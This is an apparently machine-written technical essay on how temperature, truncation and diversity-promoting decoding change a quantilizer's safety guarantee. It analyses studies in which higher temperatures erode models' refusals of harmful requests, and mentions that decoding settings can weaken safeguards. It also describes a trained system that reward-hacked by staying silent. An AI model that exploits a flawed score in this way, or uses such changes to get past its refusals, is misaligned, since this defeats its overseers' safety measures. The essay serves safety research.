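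Drawing more samples and returning a random one of the best is safer in this respect. If one of a thousand samples is a non-refusal and the procedure picks at random from the top hundred, it returns that sample at most one time in a hundred. But on a prompt where a tenth of the samples are non-refusals, they could fill the top hundred.

If every sample had the same independent 8.1 percent chance of failing to be a refusal, ten samples would include a failure for

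$$1 - 0.919^{10} \approx 57\%$$

of prompts. The observed figures are much lower, averaging about 23 percent across the seven models. Part of the difference comes from how the study counts degenerate text. An output that dissolves into nonsense is no longer a refusal, so it lowers the average of 91.9 percent, but it isn't a coherent non-refusal either, so it doesn't count towards the figures in the table.

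The larger part, at least for Qwen2.5, comes from clustering, meaning that failures fall repeatedly on the same prompts. If a fifth of prompts failed 40 percent of the time and the rest never did, the average failure rate would be 8 percent, but ten samples would include a failure for only about 20 percent of prompts. On the refused prompts that the benchmarks label harmful, 6.2 percent of Qwen2.5's samples at T = 2 were coherent non-refusals and 1.2 percent were degenerate or unclassifiable. If failures were independent, ten samples would include at least one for 54 percent of these prompts when degenerate outputs are counted as failures, and for 47 percent when they are not. The measured figure for all of the model's refused prompts was 25 percent, and clustering is the obvious explanation for most of the gap.

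In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful requests through four tuned models at four temperatures from 0 to 1, with five random seeds at each. Between 18 and 28 percent of the requests, depending on the model, received different verdicts in different runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89 percent of the requests related to copyright were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Requests with obviously alarming words also tended to get more consistent responses. The failures seem to concentrate on requests where training gave the model no clear rule to follow.

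Because failures cluster, the failure rate is below the benchmark average on most prompts and above it on a few. The average is therefore a poor guide to any one task, and a developer who plans to draw a thousand samples for a single prompt needs to know the failure rate on that prompt or on very similar ones.

### Harmful answers to prompts the model would answer

Models don't refuse most tasks that someone would give to a quantilizer. For these tasks, the relevant measurement is how often sampling turns a harmless answer into a harmful one. Howard and colleagues took the prompts that each model answered harmlessly under greedy decoding and measured the share of samples at T = 2 that the judges labelled harmful. This share ranged from 0.72 percent for Qwen3.5 to 1.40 percent for Llama 3.1.

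They describe this as a low risk, which is reasonable for a single answer but less reassuring for a procedure that selects among many. If the failures were independent and evenly spread, ten samples would include at least one harmful output for 7 to 13 percent of prompts. Clustering would lower that figure, but the study doesn't report how clustered the failures were for these prompts. A developer who accepts at most a one percent chance of harm could do almost no selection at these rates, and Llama's rate already exceeds that limit.

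The rates may not carry over to ordinary work. Safety benchmarks include many harmless prompts that deliberately resemble harmful ones, and requests for a sorting function or a bus timetable would probably produce harmful outputs less often. The study also doesn't report the rate at T = 1, so some of the harmful samples might have appeared without any increase in temperature. Others may be harmless text that the judges misread.

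### Returning the greedy refusal

Howard and colleagues propose refusal-gated decoding to restore the lost refusals. Before sampling, the system starts a greedy response to the prompt and compares it, token by token, with a list of known refusal openings. The check continues after "I", which could still become "I cannot", but ends at "I think", which matches no opening on the list. The system then discards the text and samples from the original prompt at the chosen temperature. If the match holds, the system completes the greedy response and returns it.

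Throwing away the greedy text is important, because samples that continued from it would all share the same opening. The decision also depends only on the prompt, so when a prompt passes the check, its samples have exactly the distribution they would have had without the check and keep all the variety that the higher temperature provides. When a prompt fails, all of the draws are in effect the same refusal, so scoring them cannot select anything else.

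At T = 2, the method raised the average share of preserved refusals from 91.9 to 98.3 percent. The share of refused prompts that produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples fell to between 1.5 and 11.9 percent, depending on the model. The method still used ordinary sampling for at least 98.1 percent of the prompts that a model would have answered, and the median response time for such prompts rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percent. Generating a full greedy response before every sample preserved almost the same share of refusals but nearly doubled the response time.

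Howard and colleagues also tried classifiers that screen the prompt for harmful content. Two of these preserved a similar share of refusals, but on one benchmark they switched to greedy decoding for up to 77 percent of the prompts that the model would have answered. This is a serious drawback for a developer trying to restore coverage.

The remaining failures come mainly from refusals that don't match the list. For Qwen2.5, the check missed 20 percent of greedy refusals, and about a fifth of the samples drawn for those prompts were non-refusals. Across the seven models, most of the missed refusals deflected the request, objected to it, or declined in words that weren't on the list. A variant that adds a classifier of the model's internal activations recovers some of the missed refusals and reduces the extra response time to 0.5 percent or less.

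The method can only preserve refusals that the model already makes under greedy decoding. On the largest of the three benchmarks, Llama 3.1 with greedy decoding refused 73.7 percent of the requests labeled for refusal, and the method adds no protection for the other 26.3 percent. It also preserves mistaken refusals of harmless requests. Howard and colleagues say that their results are empirical and give no formal guarantee. A more serious problem for a quantilizer is that the method leaves the sampler unchanged on prompts that the model answers, so the 0.72 to 1.40 percent of harmful samples remain. A quantilizer's guarantee also has to cover harmful answers to harmless requests, and the method protects only against harmful requests.

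### Mixed results at ordinary temperatures

Few developers use a temperature of 2, and the evidence for settings up to about 1.2 is less consistent. Jiang and colleagues found the clearest decline in safety. They sampled several responses to each prompt, usually five, and measured the share of prompts for which every response was safe. This share fell from 30 percent to below 20 percent for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek as the temperature rose to 1.2. The model was already unsafe by this standard at low temperatures, so the result may not apply to models with more thorough safety training.

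Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, compared T = 0 with T = 0.7, using min-p at the higher temperature. They fine-tuned a small Llama model and a Mistral model on harmless instruction data, repeating each run with five random seeds, and then gave the models 440 unsafe requests. The Llama-based models complied more often on average at T = 0.7, but their ranges across seeds at the two temperatures overlapped heavily. Temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based models. In the most extreme case, changing only the seed moved the compliance rate from 73 to 82 percent, so a researcher who trained only one model could easily have reached the opposite conclusion about temperature.

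The 440 requests came from an older benchmark, *SORRY-Bench*, by Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024). They had tested six models of the time and found that temperature had little effect on compliance. Compliance at T = 0.7 differed from compliance under greedy decoding by 1 to 5 percentage points, and was lower for four of the models and higher for the other two.

As Larsen raised the temperature from 0 to 1, the share of requests whose verdict changed between seeds rose for all four models, from 5 to 24 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Yet average compliance across the models was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0 percent. Larsen suggests that the text may have become too incoherent to help anyone. That seems doubtful at T = 1, where Howard and colleagues classed only 0.1 percent of Qwen2.5's samples as degenerate or unclassifiable, although they used truncation.

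A simpler explanation is that temperature moves responses both ways. Some prompts that the model refuses under greedy decoding receive an occasional answer, and some that it answers receive an occasional refusal. These changes can nearly cancel in the average, so comparing only average refusal rates can hide them. On the 1,300 prompts that the three benchmarks label for refusal, Gemma 4 E2B's refusal rate was 83.5 percent under greedy decoding and still 82.3 percent with sampling at T = 2. Yet a fifth of the prompts that it had refused under greedy decoding produced a coherent non-refusal within ten samples.

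None of this rules out deliberate misuse, and researchers have shown that people can use decoding settings to weaken a model's safeguards.

### Refusal as a proxy for cost

These studies mostly count refusals because they are easy to count. But a quantilizer's guarantee concerns expected harm, which refusal counts don't measure, since a response that isn't a refusal may do a great deal of harm or none.

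Fraser and colleagues took the responses to hate speech requests that their classifier had counted as compliance and scored each one's toxicity from 0 to 1 with an automatic tool. The average for the fine-tuned Mistral models was only about 0.3, but some responses were highly toxic. In one case, the Llama-based and Mistral-based models both complied with the same request, but only the Llama-based model's response was essentially harmless. A compliance rate counts these two responses equally. But if 99 non-refusals do 1 unit of harm each and another does 1,000, that one accounts for 91 percent of the total harm.

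Howard and colleagues' data also suggest that many non-refusals are harmless. They looked at 31 prompts where the greedy response seemed to start complying and then declined. Of the 310 samples for these prompts at T = 2, 104 were coherent non-refusals but only 31 were harmful. These prompts are few and unusual, but they show how much the two counts can differ. The main figures also include harmless prompts that the models had refused unnecessarily, and answering those is an improvement.

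Which requests a model should refuse is partly a policy choice. On Xie and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o complied with 30 percent of the requests and an earlier version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with 11 percent, although OpenAI had put more work into the newer model's safety. Xie and colleagues attribute the higher rate to rules deliberately written to let GPT-4o discuss more topics, such as medical and legal questions, and they caution that a lower compliance rate does not necessarily mean a safer model.

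Higher temperature also makes refusals harder to recognise. At T = 1, 72.5 percent of Qwen2.5's samples for refused harmful requests began with a standard refusal phrase, but at T = 2 only 47.3 percent did. Most of the other samples were still refusals, in less common wording, and coherent non-refusals rose only from 4.3 to 6.2 percent. Testing for standard phrases would therefore greatly overstate the loss of safety. Jiang and colleagues found such a test unreliable even at a temperature of 0.6, where it agreed with human labels on 70 percent of responses, compared with 88 percent for a model trained to classify unsafe text.

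Refusal rates don't measure harm in willing answers to innocent requests. A program with a security hole or a plan with a dangerous side effect can be fluent and may score well, and a quantilizer is meant to limit this kind of harm. The judges in Howard and colleagues' study looked for harmful content in responses of at most 128 tokens, which is too short for many programs or plans, and they did not run any code. The study's harmful rate on answered prompts is a closer measure of the harm a quantilizer is meant to limit than any refusal rate, but it can't show whether a higher temperature makes such hidden faults more common.

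## What changed sampling does to the quantilizer's guarantee

A quantilizer relies on its base distribution γ to make bizarre strategies rare. In MIRI's example, a system trying to reduce cancer rates could do so by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. If γ gives that plan a very low probability, a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it even if it scores well. Raising the temperature weakens this protection because it narrows the gap in probability between ordinary and bizarre outputs.

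Taylor's theorem still holds after the change, since it applies to any base distribution. If the changed sampler produces the distribution γ′, a quantilizer that draws from γ′ has an expected cost at most 1/q times that of γ′ itself. But the developer's evidence about harm is for γ, and nobody has yet established the expected cost under γ′.

There seems to be no published analysis of a quantilizer whose base has a changed temperature or cut-off. The closest work is on best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. The bounds given here for particular samplers, and the numbers that illustrate them, are calculated directly from the definitions rather than taken from the literature.

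### Carrying over old evidence

Suppose that no output is more than κ times as likely under γ′ as under γ. Since costs are never negative, multiplying γ′(x) ≤ κγ(x) by c(x) and summing over all outputs gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\gamma'}[c] \;\le\; \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c],$$

and Taylor's theorem for γ′ then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q'}[c] \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c],$$

where Q′ is the quantilizer that draws from γ′. For a harmful output with probability 0.001 and a cost of 1, the original bound at q = 0.1 is 0.01. With κ = 5 it becomes 0.05, and with κ = 100 it reaches 1 and guarantees nothing.

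A developer who doesn't know which outputs are harmful can't use a number smaller than κ. All of the harm might lie in the output whose probability grew most, and that output might score in the top fraction.

Many developers test a model with truncation switched on. Tightening the cut-off afterwards keeps κ finite, but loosening it lets the sampler return outputs that had zero probability during the tests. That makes κ infinite, so the earlier evidence gives no bound.

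The inequality also limits what a sampling change can achieve. A quantilizer on γ′ makes no output more than κ/q times as likely as it was under γ. By Taylor's optimality result, the strategy with the highest expected score under that limit is an ordinary quantilizer on γ with the smaller fraction q/κ. If all the developer knows about harm is its expected cost under γ, raising the temperature can't give a better combination of score and guarantee than keeping the original sampler and using this smaller fraction.

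Changing the sampler can still save a lot of computation. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that if the good outputs have a total probability of 1/M under the base distribution, a method that draws and scores samples may need on the order of M draws, even if its scores are perfectly accurate. With q = 0.1 and κ = 50, best-of-N needs 10 draws from the changed sampler, but 500 from the original one for the same guarantee. The other good reason to change the sampler would be new information, such as tests of γ′ showing that harmful outputs gained much less probability than κ allows.

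### Bounds for truncation

Nucleus sampling keeps a set of tokens whose probabilities total $S_t$ at step t, and divides each by $S_t$. Since $S_t$ is at least p, no token becomes more than 1/p times as likely. Over a text of L tokens the density ratio is therefore

$$\frac{\gamma'(x)}{\gamma(x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{L}\frac{1}{S_t} \;\le\; p^{-L}$$

for every output that survives, and zero for the rest. With p = 0.95 and 100 tokens, the worst case is about 169. A harm rate of 0.001 and q = 0.1 would then give a bound of 1.7, which is useless.

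The actual product is usually much smaller, because the total probability of the kept tokens is usually more than p. Suppose that 20 of the 100 steps have the five next-token probabilities from the earlier truncation example, 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.008 and 0.002, and that the other 80 steps are certain. Nucleus sampling keeps 0.96 of the probability at each of those 20 steps, so the product is 2.3 and the bound on harm is 0.023. A sampler can log $S_t$ at every step and report the exact product for each output it draws. In this example, every output that nucleus sampling can produce has the same product. In real text the products differ, and the largest can't be determined from logs alone, because the output that has it may never be drawn.

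Top-k sampling has the same formula but no fixed limit like 1/p. If a thousand tokens are equally likely at some step and k is 50, each of the 50 kept tokens becomes 20 times as likely.

### How finely the tail is divided

Temperature removes no outputs, but it makes rare ones more likely relative to common ones. Under whole-output temperature, the density ratio is

$$\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi(y)} = \frac{\pi(y)^{-(1-1/T)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'}\pi(y')^{1/T}.$$

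For T above 1, the ratio is largest for the rarest outputs, so how much a harmful set's probability grows depends on how many outputs share it. A set of n equally likely outputs with total probability m has weight $m^{1/T}n^{1-1/T}$ before rescaling. At T = 2, this weight is $\sqrt{mn}$.

Suppose the harmful outputs have a total probability of 0.001, and 999 equally likely harmless outputs share the remaining 0.999. The last column shows the harm bound for a quantilizer with q = 0.1 at T = 2. At T = 1, the bound is 0.01 in all three cases.

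| Number of harmful outputs | Harmful share at T = 1 | Harmful share at T = 2 | Harm bound at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.50 | none |

Testing at T = 1 would find the same harm rate in every row. A developer could tell the rows apart only by looking at the probabilities of the individual harmful samples. In the last row, each harmful output has a probability of one in a billion and becomes 500 times as likely. A developer who finds one such sample among a thousand can therefore multiply 1/1,000 by 500 and predict a harm rate of about one half. In general, $\mathbb{E}_{\gamma'}[c] = \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[w\,c]$, where w is the density ratio, so developers can use old labelled samples as evidence about the new sampler.

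But reweighting can only use harmful outputs that appeared in the old samples. If the harmful set contained a trillion outputs with a total probability of one in a million at T = 1, a hundred thousand samples at that temperature would probably include none of them. At T = 2, these outputs would make up 97 percent of samples.

The probability of a harmful paragraph is likely to be finely divided, because there are an enormous number of ways to phrase it, each with a tiny probability. The same is true of a harmless paragraph, so the outcome depends on which kind has its probability more finely divided.

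At very high temperatures, sampling approaches uniform, so the number of good and bad outputs matters rather than their original probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a comparable case, a quantilising agent that chooses uniformly among states whose observed reward reaches a threshold. This works when only a small fraction of all states have a falsely high reward. That assumption may be reasonable in a small simulated world, but it is a poor one for text, because useless and harmful strings vastly outnumber good ones and the score would have to exclude nearly all of them.

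### Temperature followed by min-p

When min-p follows a per-token temperature, a token survives if its original probability $p_i$ is at least $m^T p_{\max}$. Its new probability is $p_i^{1/T}$ divided by a sum over the surviving tokens, and that sum is at least $p_{\max}^{1/T}$. Its density ratio is therefore at most

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T-1}}{p_{\max}^{1/T}} \;\le\; \frac{(m^T p_{\max})^{1/T-1}}{p_{\max}^{1/T}} = \frac{m^{1-T}}{p_{\max}}.$$

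At m = 0.1 and T = 2, the bound is 10 divided by the probability of the leading token. In the five-token example, the bound is 11.1 and the largest actual ratio is 4.2, for the third token. Without min-p, the fifth token would have a ratio of 14.9.

A factor of 4.2 is tolerable at one step, but the factors multiply across steps. In the 100-token text with 20 open steps, an output that takes the third token at every open step becomes about three trillion times as likely, and the general bound on the increase over those steps is nearly $10^{21}$. Few outputs gain that much. The typical ratio of new to old probability, as a geometric mean over outputs from the changed sampler, is about 53. If all 100 steps were open, it would be about 400 million. So even ordinary outputs at T = 2 may be ones that the developer's tests at T = 1 had almost no chance of producing.

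Truncating before raising the temperature gives a much better bound. Each surviving token has at least m times the probability of the leading one, so the same derivation limits the ratio to $m^{-(1-1/T)}/p_{\max}$. With m = 0.1, the numerator never exceeds 10 at any temperature. At T = 3 it is 4.6, compared with 100 when the temperature is applied first. In the five-token example, though, truncating first restores less coverage because only the leading token survives. The twenty open steps then have a combined ratio of 8.2, and there is only one possible text.

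### Average distances between distributions

Since the worst ratio is so large, a developer might prefer to report an average measure of change, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a changed sampler, this is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the outputs it draws. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a bound by Beirami and colleagues on the divergence of best-of-N sampling from the base distribution. The divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 nats for N = 10 and 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. Temperature can add more than selection does. The 20 open steps at T = 2 with min-p add up to 4 nats, and a hundred would add up to 20.

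A small divergence doesn't limit harm. Suppose a change raises the probability of one harmful output from one in a million to one in a thousand and shrinks all other probabilities in proportion. The harm increases a thousandfold, but the KL divergence is only 0.006 nats and the total variation distance is only 0.001. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, whether best-of-N finds a rare exploit (an output that scores well without doing the task) depends on the exploit's probability under the base and the number of draws. With a thousand draws, the change in this example would raise the chance of finding the output from 0.1 percent to 63 percent.

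Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) raise a related problem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, which considers a base that only approximates a trusted source. Small KL divergences between successive distributions don't guarantee a small divergence overall. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, a model that imitates the person gives it a small probability, and the final system copies the model exactly. The imitation is good in the sense that training normally measures, yet the system's divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes does something the person never does. Bounds on density ratios, however, can be multiplied. If selection raises an action's probability by at most a factor of 1/q and the sampling change raises it by at most a factor of κ, together they raise it by at most κ/q. This still gives no bound relative to the person in the example, because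 the ratio of the model's probability to the person's is already infinite for that action.

Cohen and colleagues argue that this problem grows worse in unfamiliar situations. An open-minded imitator must leave some probability on actions its demonstrator would never take, because it hasn't seen enough to exclude them. An optimizer can then build a strategy from those actions with only a small KL divergence from the imitator. They proved a version of this for an idealised Bayesian imitator that favours simple patterns, and tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The trained system played a teacher and received reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive, with a fixed limit on total KL divergence over the whole conversation.

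With a budget of 20 nats, the system learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral, which gave a steady reward, and once the silence had begun, continuing it added very little divergence. A budget of 10 nats produced a weaker form of this behaviour. A judging model preferred the original model's transcripts to those of the two trained versions in 89 and 85 percent of comparisons respectively. Lengthening the conversations under the same budget lowered the divergence per token but did not make silence rarer. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to count total divergence rather than divergence per token. The advice also applies to sampling settings, where 0.2 nats per open step sounds small but adds up over many steps. Temperature by itself doesn't search for exploits as their trained system did, but a quantilizer's selection step searches whatever outputs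 the sampler makes available.

They also prove that total variation distance is a worse constraint than KL divergence. If a system maximizes a flawed score within a limit on total variation, only the actions that the score ranks highest become more likely, even when the base is the trusted source itself.

An average less pessimistic than κ can still give a valid bound if the developer knows more about the cost. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse best-of-N with two measures of how well a base distribution covers a target. The stricter measure is the largest density ratio between target and base, and the weaker one is the average of that ratio over outputs from the target. They note that the largest ratio can be exponentially large while the average stays modest.

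Treating the changed sampler as the target, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\gamma'}[c] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\gamma'}\!\left[\tfrac{\gamma'}{\gamma}\right]\;\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c^2]}.$$

For the text with 20 open steps, the average ratio is about 13,000, compared with a maximum of three trillion. If each harmful output counts as 1 unit of harm, and such outputs have a total probability of one in a hundred million under γ, the expected harm under γ′ is at most 0.011. The bound with κ would give no useful limit here. This is an improvement, but no ordinary test could establish that the harm rate under γ is that low.

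### Limiting the ratio by design

Because γ and γ′ come from the same model, software can compute the density ratio w = γ′(x)/γ(x) for any output x it draws. A developer can therefore enforce a limit κ on the ratio instead of proving that one holds. The software draws an output from γ′, always keeps it if w is at most κ, and otherwise keeps it with probability κ/w. It then returns each output x with probability at most κγ(x), so the original evidence about γ still applies, weakened by a factor of at most κ, as long as the system does something harmless whenever it discards an output.

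Cohen and colleagues propose a theoretical base distribution that works in a similar way. Their imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the trusted source gives it. With high probability, no action is more likely under the imitator than under the trusted source, so any system within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the source. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator at a practical scale. Capping the ratio between two samplers is much easier, but it only bounds γ′ relative to γ and can't make γ trustworthy.

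Redrawing after each discarded output weakens the cap from κ to κ/a, where a is the fraction of outputs the procedure keeps. For example, if every output from γ′ had a ratio of either 50 or zero, a cap of 10 would discard four out of five outputs, and redrawing would bring the ratio back to 50.

Another approach is to draw from the original sampler and apply the temperature afterwards, when choosing among the samples. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) develop a method of this kind in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*. They start from the usual objective for preference training, with its KL penalty for drifting from a reference model p. Adding a multiple of log p to the score turns out to be equivalent to measuring the divergence from a reference at a different temperature. The optimum is

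$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; p(y)^{\alpha}\,e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where α is one over the reference's temperature and β sets the weight of the score r. Unlike a higher temperature after tuning, this flattens only the reference, while the score keeps its full strength. The system is also no longer anchored to the distribution that the developer trusted, because the penalty now measures distance from the flattened version.

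To approximate this optimum, their method draws n samples from p and chooses one with a probability that depends on its score and its likelihood under p. As with best-of-N, no output can become more than n times as likely as it was under p, whatever α is, so the quantilizer's original evidence still holds up to a factor of n. But the method can't restore an output that is too rare to appear among the draws. It therefore offers a guarantee to developers who need better selection, but not to those whose main problem is that the outputs they want are effectively absent from p.

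Wang and colleagues chose the weights by maximizing accuracy on 200 calibration questions. On multiple-choice questions about images, when the score was highly accurate, the best α was close to zero, which amounts to ignoring the reference model. This was harmless because there were only five possible answers. In a test on school mathematics that combined four models, the weight on one reference model's likelihood was negative, so the method favoured answers that were less likely under that model. Average accuracy rose from 44 to 64 percent. These weights make sense if the goal is accuracy, but the calibration did not account for any harm that was rare under the reference model. Wang and colleagues did not test safety, which they list as future work.

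Huang and colleagues limit the density ratio by changing how outputs are selected. Their algorithm multiplies each output's base probability by how far its score exceeds a threshold, which penalises the average density ratio. Because scores have a maximum, the largest ratio is limited too. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N first rose and then fell as N grew, because it increasingly selected wrong answers with high scores. The new algorithm's penalty limited how far it raised the score, and its accuracy did not decline in this way.

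*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) objects that staying close to the base in this way is too conservative in practice because it rules out better responses that are slightly unusual. Its own method, caution, kept improving on school mathematics as N grew. The objection has some force for a tuned model, which may give a response low probability for reasons unrelated to harm. But the evidence concerns accuracy, which a developer can check. A quantilizer's limit is meant for harm that nobody has thought to check for, and a correct answer is little evidence about whether a response causes such harm.

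### When a sampling change is a net gain

If we knew only κ, raising the temperature could never improve the combination of score and guarantee. It can if harmful outputs gain proportionally less probability than desired ones. Suppose the desired outputs have total probability d and the harmful outputs h, and the change multiplies d by G and h by H. Let each harmful output have a cost of 1.

If the desired outputs score highest and d is at most q, the original quantilizer returns one of them with probability d/q. After the change, a larger fraction q′ = Gq gives the same probability, as long as Gq is at most 1, because

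$$\frac{Gd}{Gq} = \frac{d}{q}.$$

The bound on harm changes from h/q to

$$\frac{Hh}{Gq},$$

so it improves only if G exceeds H.

Suppose that 10 desired outputs have a total probability of 0.001, 1,000 harmful outputs have a total of 0.0001, and 100 ordinary outputs share the rest. At whole-output T = 2, the total for desired outputs rises to 0.0096 and the total for harmful ones to 0.030, so the ratio of harmful to desired probability increases from 0.1 to 3.2. The table compares this with the opposite case, with 1,000 desired outputs and 10 harmful ones but the same initial totals. Both cases start at q = 0.01, where the quantilizer returns a desired output a tenth of the time.

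| | G | H | Harm bound at T = 1 | Harm bound at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 desired, 1,000 harmful | 9.6 | 304 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 desired, 10 harmful | 91 | 29 | 0.01 | 0.0032 |

When the outputs within each set are equally likely, the comparison depends only on their individual probabilities:

$$\frac{G}{H} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{harmful}}}{\pi_{\text{desired}}}\right)^{1-1/T}$$

Raising the temperature improves the bound when each harmful output is more probable than each desired one. This could happen in programming, where a popular but insecure way of querying a database may be much more common than an unusual secure one. It is less likely when tuning has specifically suppressed the harmful outputs, as it has for most requests that are obviously dangerous.

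Even when H exceeds G, the change reduces the number of samples needed. In the first row, q rises from 0.01 to 0.096, so best-of-N needs about 10 samples instead of 100. A developer whose original bound was far below the acceptable level might accept a higher bound for fewer samples, although a bound of 0.32 would rarely be acceptable.

### Token probabilities and the gain test

Token-by-token temperature can multiply the probabilities of two outputs by different factors, even if the outputs were equally likely before. In the earlier pair of one-in-a-million outputs, the first has six tokens of probability 0.1 and the second has a single very unlikely token. At T = 2 without truncation, the first becomes about 244 times as likely and the second about 1,000 times.

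If the first output is a useful solution and the second a harmful answer behind a strongly suppressed opening, H is about four times G and the bound gets worse. Adding min-p with m = 0.1 after the temperature removes the suppressed opening, so H falls to zero while G remains 244, and the bound improves. A more weakly suppressed opening would survive, but at these settings a single surviving token can gain at most a factor of about 10 when the leading token has nearly all the probability. In the earlier example of a model that complies with a harmful request 3 percent of the time, compliance rises to 15 percent, so H is only 5.

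Combining temperature with truncation is most promising if safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, as a finding cited by Howard and colleagues suggests. Harmful answers may then gain less probability than useful solutions whose improbability is spread over many steps. However, the calculation assumes that the rest of a harmful answer is certain once it has begun. In a long answer, harmful variants can gain probability at every later step where more than one token is plausible. Min-p also has no suppressed opening to remove when an answer complies with the request but contains a hidden fault, such as a security hole.

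G and H are still largely unknown for real models. Howard and colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5 imply that coherent non-refusals of harmful requests grew by a factor of only 1.4 between T = 1 and T = 2. But non-refusals are an imperfect measure of harm, and the study did not measure how much more often the model produced useful outputs it had previously missed. The programming experiments measured the variety of correct solutions but not harm. A developer needs both factors measured on the same model and task, with the same sampling settings.

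### Errors in the score

Hidden harm is one reason for a high-scoring output to be worse than it looks. Another is that the score may simply be wrong about quality. Huang and colleagues measure a score's error as its average squared difference from the true reward, over outputs drawn from the base. They prove that for any selection method there are cases where its expected reward falls short of a target strategy's by at least

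$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where ε² is the average squared error and C, which must be at least 16, is the target's average density ratio to the base. A rarer target has a larger C and therefore a larger possible shortfall.

Their analysis assumes a fixed base, but it extends to a changed sampler. Suppose the target strategy picks one of the desired outputs at random and the score is wrong only on the harmful ones. If the outputs within each set are equally likely, the change divides C by G and multiplies ε² by H. The possible shortfall changes by a factor of $\sqrt{H/G}$, so it shrinks when H < G, the same condition as for the harm bound.

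In the first example of the gain test, C is 1,000 at T = 1. If the score overrates each harmful output by 1, ε² is 0.0001 and the formula gives a shortfall of 0.08. At T = 2, C falls to 104, but ε² rises to 0.030 and the shortfall rises to 0.44. The higher temperature makes the desired outputs easier to draw but makes the score less reliable on the samples it ranks. A score that performed well in tests at T = 1 may therefore need new training data sampled at the higher temperature before it can be used to select safely among the outputs that temperature restores.

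## Diversity-promoting decoding and mixing in the pretrained model

A higher temperature flattens the probability distribution for every token, although most token choices don't affect which solution the model gives. Other methods vary only a few important choices, such as the plan behind an answer. These methods don't require changing the model's weights, as restoring pretrained layers or retraining on varied solutions does, or training a classifier, as selective sampling does. A developer can also draw some outputs from the pretrained model itself.

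### Sampling a plan before the answer

*Intent Factored Generation* (Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) splits sampling into two stages. The model first writes a short intent, such as a few keywords or a summary, at a higher temperature, then writes the answer conditioned on it at a lower one. Changing one word of the intent can change the whole answer, so randomness in the intent varies the answer more than randomness in the wording does. In longer tasks the two stages alternate. In code, for example, each intent is a comment that covers the next one to three lines.

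They tested this on 182 competitive programming problems with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. Plain sampling and the new method each used the temperatures that had worked best on an earlier set of problems.

| Attempts per problem | Solved with plain sampling | Solved with intents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 30 |
| 5 | 45 | 50 |
| 10 | 48 | 55 |

Plain sampling worked best at a temperature of only 0.52 and did worse at higher ones, so raising the temperature alone could not have produced the gain of seven problems. That gain is small, though, and the new method's best temperatures were also modest, at 0.73 for the intents and 0.60 for the code. With the two temperatures set equal, the method still beat plain sampling on code, but by less. On mathematics, equal temperatures worked just as well as different ones, so some of the benefit comes from writing a plan.

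Ahmed and colleagues also built intents into preference training and scored the resulting model on 15 undesirable traits, including toxicity and threats. It matched or beat an ordinarily trained model on nine and did worse on the other six. They caution that on reasoning tasks the method helps only with a reliable verifier, because a noisy one can reward wrong answers.

Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, deliberately vary the plans. Their method, GROOT, prompts a model to draw a tree of the decisions in a problem and pick several distinct paths through it. Each path becomes a hidden instruction for a separate call that writes a solution. They developed GROOT to produce training data, but they also counted how many problems the samples solved before any training.

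The test used 1,833 programming problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had solved at most twice in 64 ordinary attempts. With four samples per problem, ordinary sampling solved 42 of them, sampling at T = 1.5 solved 60, and GROOT solved 155. Choosing problems that ordinary sampling rarely solved favours any other sampler, so it is fairer to compare GROOT with sampling at T = 1.5 than with ordinary sampling. GROOT's extra planning call adds about a quarter to the compute, which is too little to explain the difference.

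Gurung and colleagues estimate that sampling at T = 1.5 would need about 26 attempts to match four from GROOT. The true number is probably lower, because the estimate scales down proportionally from the 379 problems solved in 64 attempts. The same scaling would predict 24 problems solved in four attempts, but the actual number was 60.

A further sweep supports using a higher temperature for the plan than for the solution. Raising the planning temperature from 0.1 to 2 increased the number of problems GROOT solved from 146 to 169, averaged over solution temperatures. Raising the solution temperature helped only up to T = 1.

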